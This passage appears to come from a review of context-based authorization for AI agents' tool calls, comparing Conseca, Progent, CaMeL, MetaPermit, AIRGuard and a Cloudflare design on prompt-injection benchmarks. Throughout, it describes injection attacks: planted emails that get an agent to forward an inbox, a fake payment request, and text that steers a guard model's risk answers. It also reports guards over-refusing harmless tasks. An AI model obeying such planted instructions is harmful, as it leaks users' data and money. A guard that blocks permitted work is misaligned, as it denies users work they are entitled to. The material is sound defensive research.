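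Computing risk for each request also makes it less clear who should be held responsible when a permission leads to a leak. An official who applies a fixed label can point to the rule. With Fuzzy MLS, the analyst chose to use her risk budget, but a security officer set the limits and someone else chose the numbers in the formula. The RAdAC proposal mentions the likely objection that giving secrets to uncleared people is illegal, but leaves the legal obstacles for a later transition plan.

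Cheng and colleagues would put much of the responsibility on the user. The system would log each exception, and managers would periodically compare the risk each employee had taken with the results she had produced, rewarding those who achieved more for the same risk. This gives employees a reason to be careful, but an employee might be rewarded for a useful report long before anyone discovered that one of her sources had leaked.

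## Authorizing agent actions by task and context

Fuzzy MLS could score a request only after people had chosen numbers for temptation, need and the value of a file. The formula did not account for what the analyst was trying to do. Language models can read a user's request and compare it with a proposed action, so researchers have begun to use them to help authorize agents' tool calls. This creates a new weakness because an attacker may have written some of the text the model reads.

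Most tests of these designs therefore use prompt injection. Several use the AgentDojo benchmark, which gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks involving email, team chat, banking and travel, and hides hostile instructions in the data the agent retrieves. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Researchers also report the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, since an agent that refused everything would resist every attack.

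### Rules written for one task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that writes new rules for every task. A language model receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools and any other context the developer has chosen to trust. It returns conditions on each tool's arguments, with a plain-language reason for each condition. An ordinary program then checks every proposed action against these conditions without using a model. If the program refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

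For a request to organize files, Conseca might allow the delete command only on paths that start with /tmp/, a standard place for temporary files. In another example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work. The generated rules forbid it to delete email and let it send email only from Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line.

The model that writes the rules never receives the emails themselves, so an instruction hidden in one of them cannot affect the rules. The model may also lack information about what a task requires. For example, if Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email says, the model does not receive the manager's instructions.

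Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 file and email tasks on a Linux machine, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks with no restrictions and 12 with Conseca. It also completed about 12 under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion, but none under a fixed ban on all changes, because every task involved writing something.

A security test of Conseca used a planted email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The rules changed with the task, but one planted email isn't enough to estimate an attack success rate. Writing the rules can add seconds to each task.

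Conseca's rules stay the same until the task ends. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the rules as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

1. The initial rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes rules that also allow reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting on Slack.
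3. The agent finds the Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden order to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model may ignore it, or may propose a rule that allows sending email.

Before new rules take effect, a program called an SMT solver compares them with the old ones by logical proof. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

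A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new rules must not allow any call that the old ones refused. Step 3 passes the test, while the additions in steps 2 and 4 fail it and need approval. Replacing permission to message Alice with permission to message Bob would also fail, although the number of permitted calls stays the same. An injection therefore cannot widen the rules unnoticed. But the solver shows only that steps 2 and 4 both add permissions, so the approver still has to work out which one is legitimate.

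With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on task completion. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every added permission to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check stopped nothing. The initial rules, without updates, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from deciding what the task needed before the agent read anything untrusted.

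Only 6 percent of the updates added permissions, so a person would receive few requests. When a reviewer judged each request, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious recipient. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts were far less careful.

Progent queries a model after each tool call to decide whether the rules need revising, and queries it again to write any revision. Shi and colleagues do not report how much delay this adds.

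### Tracking where each argument came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a rule that a developer wrote in advance.

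Suppose a user asks the agent to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The planning model writes a program that reads the channel, has the other model extract the address, and sends the message. A stranger has posted a false address for Bob, and the extracting model returns it. The planning model never receives the channel's contents, so the program stays the same, but the message would go to the stranger. If the rule for sending messages requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the message.

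The interpreter would also block Bob's real address if it came from the channel, because provenance shows who could have influenced a value, not whether the value is correct.

CaMeLoT, an extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, puts sources in a strict order from most to least trusted: fixed text in the program, details from the user, results from untrusted tools, and output from the extracting model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted rank among them:

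rank(result) = max(rank of each input)

Like the effective ring in Multics, this calculation assumes the worst about a value's history.

That caution causes false refusals. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems completed 42 tasks and blocked 17, or about 18 percent. Another 22 failed under both because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might have avoided. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's original evaluation, in which the agent completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with almost no successful attacks but used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

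CaMeL checks calls one at a time while the program runs. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before it starts, so it can cover rules about the order of actions and whether required actions are completed. For example, a security team may require its agent to close every incident ticket it opens. A monitor that can only stop actions cannot make the agent close a ticket, but a check before the program runs can at least reject a program that leaves a ticket open.

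Nikolaou and colleagues tested such rules on seven unsafe plans, which they designed to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The result shows what the extension adds, but not how often agents make such plans.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each with CaMeL's separation of planning from data. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider.

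The first two agents' plans did not change. But the coordinating agent put the summary, with the planted instruction, inside its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of trials without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with separate channels. The flaw rarely led to a successful attack in those tests. Using separate channels also reduced the number of tasks completed, though less for stronger models.

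### Five answers and a fixed rule

In MetaPermit, which Ma and colleagues propose, a model describes each tool call but does not decide whether to allow it. The model answers five questions about the call, choosing each answer from a fixed list.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| How clear is the user's goal? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
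| How risky is the action? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as optional support, not at all |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

An ordinary program then applies a fixed rule to the answers. It refuses the call if the user wants no action, the goal is incomprehensible, the tool does not serve the goal, or the request does not justify the arguments. It allows the remaining low-risk calls. It allows the remaining high-risk calls only if the goal is clear and the tool serves it directly or as a prerequisite. There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible sets of answers, and 8 of them lead to permission.

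In Ma and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. The agent reads her transactions and finds a note in which Eve pretends to be Alice and asks for $1,500. Paying Bob and paying Eve are both high-risk uses of the same tool, and the tool serves the goal in both cases. The payments differ only in that Alice's request justifies using Bob's account number but not Eve's. The program blocks the payment to Eve and returns the reason to the agent, which can still pay Bob.

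An auditor can list all 96 outcomes in advance, much as with fixed tiers, and trace a bad decision to a particular wrong answer, but cannot know beforehand which answers the model will give.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer set of 60 open-ended tasks in which text from third parties is sometimes useful. With Qwen3-235B as both the agent and the guard, attack success fell from 26.5 percent to zero. The share of tasks completed on AgentDojo rose from about 65 to 71 percent, perhaps because attacks no longer distracted the agent. On AgentDyn that share fell from about 59 to 14 percent, while CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

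The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL because the figures partly measure how well each model writes CaMeL programs. Ma and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, the other large model in their tests, often wrote programs that fetched information and then stopped.

They also compared MetaPermit with a simpler guard, in which the same model receives the same information and answers "permit" or "deny".

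| Model | Guard | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Five answers and a fixed rule | 0.20% | 45.66% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Direct answer | 0.61% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B | Five answers and a fixed rule | 0.00% | 29.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct answer | 0.25% | 12.75% |

The direct guard let few attacks through, but with Qwen3-235B it blocked much more legitimate work than MetaPermit did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answer, which they call the only difference between the guards, but their published prompts differ in other ways. MetaPermit's prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain injections and instructions for judging each question. The direct guard's much shorter prompt has no such warning, so better instructions may explain some of MetaPermit's advantage.

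The fixed rule made decisions somewhat more consistent. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each. The direct guard gave the same decision every time for 32 percent of the requests, and MetaPermit did so for 42 percent. MetaPermit allowed the other requests in some runs and refused them in others. The rule always gives the same decision for the same five answers, but those answers were identical in all 20 runs for only 6 percent of the requests.

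### Risk estimates that can only tighten control

*AIRGuard* starts from the principle that only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize an agent's actions, although text the agent reads may inform its reasoning. The guard handles each tool call in four steps.

1. It translates the call into a standard form that gives the capability (such as reading or executing), the target, the expected effect and the source that prompted the call.
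2. It compares this with the agent's current authority, a record of who granted which capabilities, for which targets and for how long.
3. If the action is sensitive, it estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high.
4. It chooses one of seven responses: allow, allow with an audit record, ask the user, inspect further, run in a sandbox, quarantine, or block.

The risk estimate can make the response stricter, but it cannot permit an action outside the agent's authority. Suppose a user asks for a report on some local files, and one of the files describes an outside address as the "audit" endpoint for reports. Even if the risk estimate were wrongly low, the agent could not simply send the report there, because the user's task did not include sending anything.

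Fuzzy MLS, by contrast, granted access whenever the risk score was low enough. In STARS, too, a low score for one proposed use could partly offset a high score for the tool. The AIRGuard rule limits the damage from a risk estimate that is too low, but it depends heavily on the record of authority. The guard obstructs legitimate work if that record is too narrow, while a record that is too broad may cover an attack, which only the risk estimate can then stop.

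*AIRGuard* reports results on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many hidden in skills and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones in areas such as finance and law. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guard cut attack success on AgentTrap from 36.3 to 5.5 percent, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 88 to 84 percent. On DTAP-150 it cut attack success from 7 to 1 percent, but completion fell from 90 to 72 percent.

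The guard depends heavily on recognizing dangerous actions. With two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks succeeded despite the guard, and in 11 of these, it did not identify the decisive action as risky.

Some of the successes came from very broad restrictions. In one case, a script for adding a slide to a presentation would also have inserted a hidden note. The agent had authority to read, write and respond but not to run programs, so the script never ran, and the agent told the user it could not complete the task. A fixed ban on running programs would have had the same result.

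### Comparing the results

The table gives one or two main results for each design. The tests used different models and attacks, so only the CaMeL and MetaPermit rows are directly comparable.

| Design | Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 Linux tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | One planted email, no rate | 70% → 60% | One model call per task |
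| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | One or two model calls after each tool call |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.5% | 62% → 42% | 2.8 times the tokens in its original test |
| MetaPermit | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.0% | 62% → 50% | One model call per tool call |
| AIRGuard | DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | A check on every call, with a risk estimate for sensitive ones |
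| AIRGuard | AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | The same |

Whether such a guard is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an agent that uses Claude Haiku 4.5 receives 1,000 tasks, 10 of which involve an attack. At the DTAP-150 rates, AIRGuard would prevent about 1.2 successful attacks and make about 178 of the other 990 tasks fail. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about 150 times as much harm as a failed task. On AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex completed as many harmless tasks with the guard as without it, so at those rates this tradeoff would not arise.

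The benefit also shrinks as models themselves become better at resisting attacks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, only 2.9 percent of attacks on MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded with no guard. MetaPermit reduced that to 0.1 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 63 to 54 percent.

These figures are little guide to honest mistakes, which were more common than injections in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Conseca, Progent and MetaPermit compare an action with the user's task, so they might stop an agent that strays from it. CaMeL helps less. If its planning model writes the wrong path into a delete command, the interpreter treats that path as trusted because it did not come from an outside source.

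### Coding agents and Cloudflare's proposal

Some coding agents already authorize actions partly by context. Ma and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both combine coarse permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. Claude Code's checker has access to a project's Git status and also considers the target's state. MetaPermit has no separate question about the target's state.

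Ma and colleagues' direct guard resembles the model-based part of these products, but its error rates do not apply to them because it used different models and a short prompt, and had no permission rules to handle the simpler cases.

The internet company Cloudflare has proposed putting less weight on such judgements. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, argues for giving each agent so little power that there is less to judge. A person defines a template for a type of task, such as reading three named tables and posting to one channel. When a task starts, the system works out the most the agent may do:

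ceiling = template ∩ authority of the person or system that started the task ∩ authority of the agent service

The system then applies any further limits from the owners of the data. During the task it can remove permissions but never add them.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. It may also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and to support cases before letting the agent read it. The agent then reads a ledger in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries to follow the instruction but no longer has the access to do so.

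This works like the payroll monitor, except that the person who writes the policy can choose which permissions each event removes. Nobody can restore a removed permission during the task, so work that needs it has to start as a new task with its own approval.

The proposal is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no error rates for it. According to Silverlock, broad restrictions will also block harmless actions, but records of those refusals could be used to improve the template for later tasks. An agent that serves several people is harder to handle. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice could reveal them to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both may see would make it much less useful, and a complete solution is probably not yet possible, according to Silverlock.

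### When the context is hostile

The main objection to all these designs is that the text used to make a decision can also lead to the wrong one. A planted message has no effect on a fixed tier, but it may lead a model to conclude that Alice wanted a transfer to Eve. Silverlock warns that an attacker can influence a system's estimate of the user's intent through the same text that influences the agent. Keeping trusted and untrusted text apart is difficult in practice. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, found that attackers could get their text treated as more trusted than it should be in all 12 agent products they examined, including Codex and Claude Code.

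A common reply is to constrain the model's judgement with limits that no text can change. An experiment with GPT-5.4-mini in *AIRGuard* supports this approach. Putting the guard's policy in the agent's prompt lowered attack success on DTAP-150 from 22 to 17 percent. Enforcing the policy in a separate program lowered attack success to 4 percent, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 86 to 75 percent.

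Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit by giving its model 95 malicious tool calls, along with injected text that revealed the five questions and the rule and told the model which answers to give. The system refused all 95. The injection changed the risk answer to "low" in 16.8 percent of the calls, but it never changed the answer about whether the user's request justified the arguments. Risk was the easiest answer to manipulate, which is a good reason not to let a low risk estimate grant permission by itself.

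This was one style of attack on MiniMax-M2.7, a model that already resists most injections. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5 percent of attacks in the ordinary tests succeeded despite MetaPermit.

Outer limits also do not stop attacks that stay within them. Shi and colleagues give the example of text that persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. An agent allowed to book any hotel could be persuaded to book the attacker's without any extra permission. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests.

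Another reply is to base the decision only on trusted inputs, as Conseca does when it writes rules and CaMeL does when it plans. This protects the decision only if developers correctly identify which inputs to trust. Conseca's prototype trusted the names of files and folders, but a stranger may have chosen the name of a downloaded attachment. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, the notification agent trusted a request that contained text from the database.

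Retrieved text may influence MetaPermit's answers about whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is. Ma and colleagues write that it cannot, because these answers depend only on the user's request, but in the test with 95 malicious calls, the answers changed in the attacker's favor in 2.1 and 1.1 percent of cases. Some of this may be chance, since the model's answers vary anyway. But one model gives all five answers together, with the retrieved text in its input. To guarantee that the text has no influence, the system would have to answer those two questions in a separate step without it.

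Even perfectly protected rules may not be enough if they cover only one action at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that although the model that writes Conseca's rules does not read untrusted text, the agent still does. An attacker who controls the agent could predict the rules and have it propose a series of steps that each look harmless but together do damage, and stopping this requires rules that cover the whole session.

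Relying on trusted inputs also rules out some useful work. Many people want an agent that can read a message and follow the instructions in it, but a planning model cannot plan this work without seeing the message. AgentDyn contains tasks where outside text is useful in this way, which is probably one reason CaMeL completed none of them.

The remaining option is to refuse when unsure. Progent blocks any call that matches none of its rules, and MetaPermit refuses if the model's answers are incomplete or unreadable. This avoids allowing actions by default in unclear cases, but it adds to the false refusals. On DTAP-150, a judging model rated AIRGuard as clearly too cautious on 6 to 18 percent of the harmless tasks, depending on the agent's model.

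A refusal does less harm if the agent can recover from it. Ma and colleagues reran 70 attack cases in which MetaPermit had refused at least one call. Agents that received a full explanation completed 60 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 53 percent after a bare refusal and 50 percent with no message.

### Fixed tiers inside these designs

All of these systems use some fixed labels. Progent lets an organization write permanent rules that take priority over the generated ones. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used such rules to allow non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to keep hand-written rules or user confirmation for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. AIRGuard sorts capabilities into fixed types and assigns sources to trust tiers. Cloudflare's templates define an agent's permissions before it starts.

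The permanent rules in Progent and Conseca mostly cover the safest and most dangerous actions, where circumstances seem least likely to affect whether an action should be allowed. Reading ordinary data is usually safe, while unlocking a door for the wrong person may be impossible to undo. Context then matters most for the actions in between, such as sending an email or deleting a folder.

A rule that always allows read-only tools is safe only if another control limits what the agent may do after it reads private data or planted instructions.
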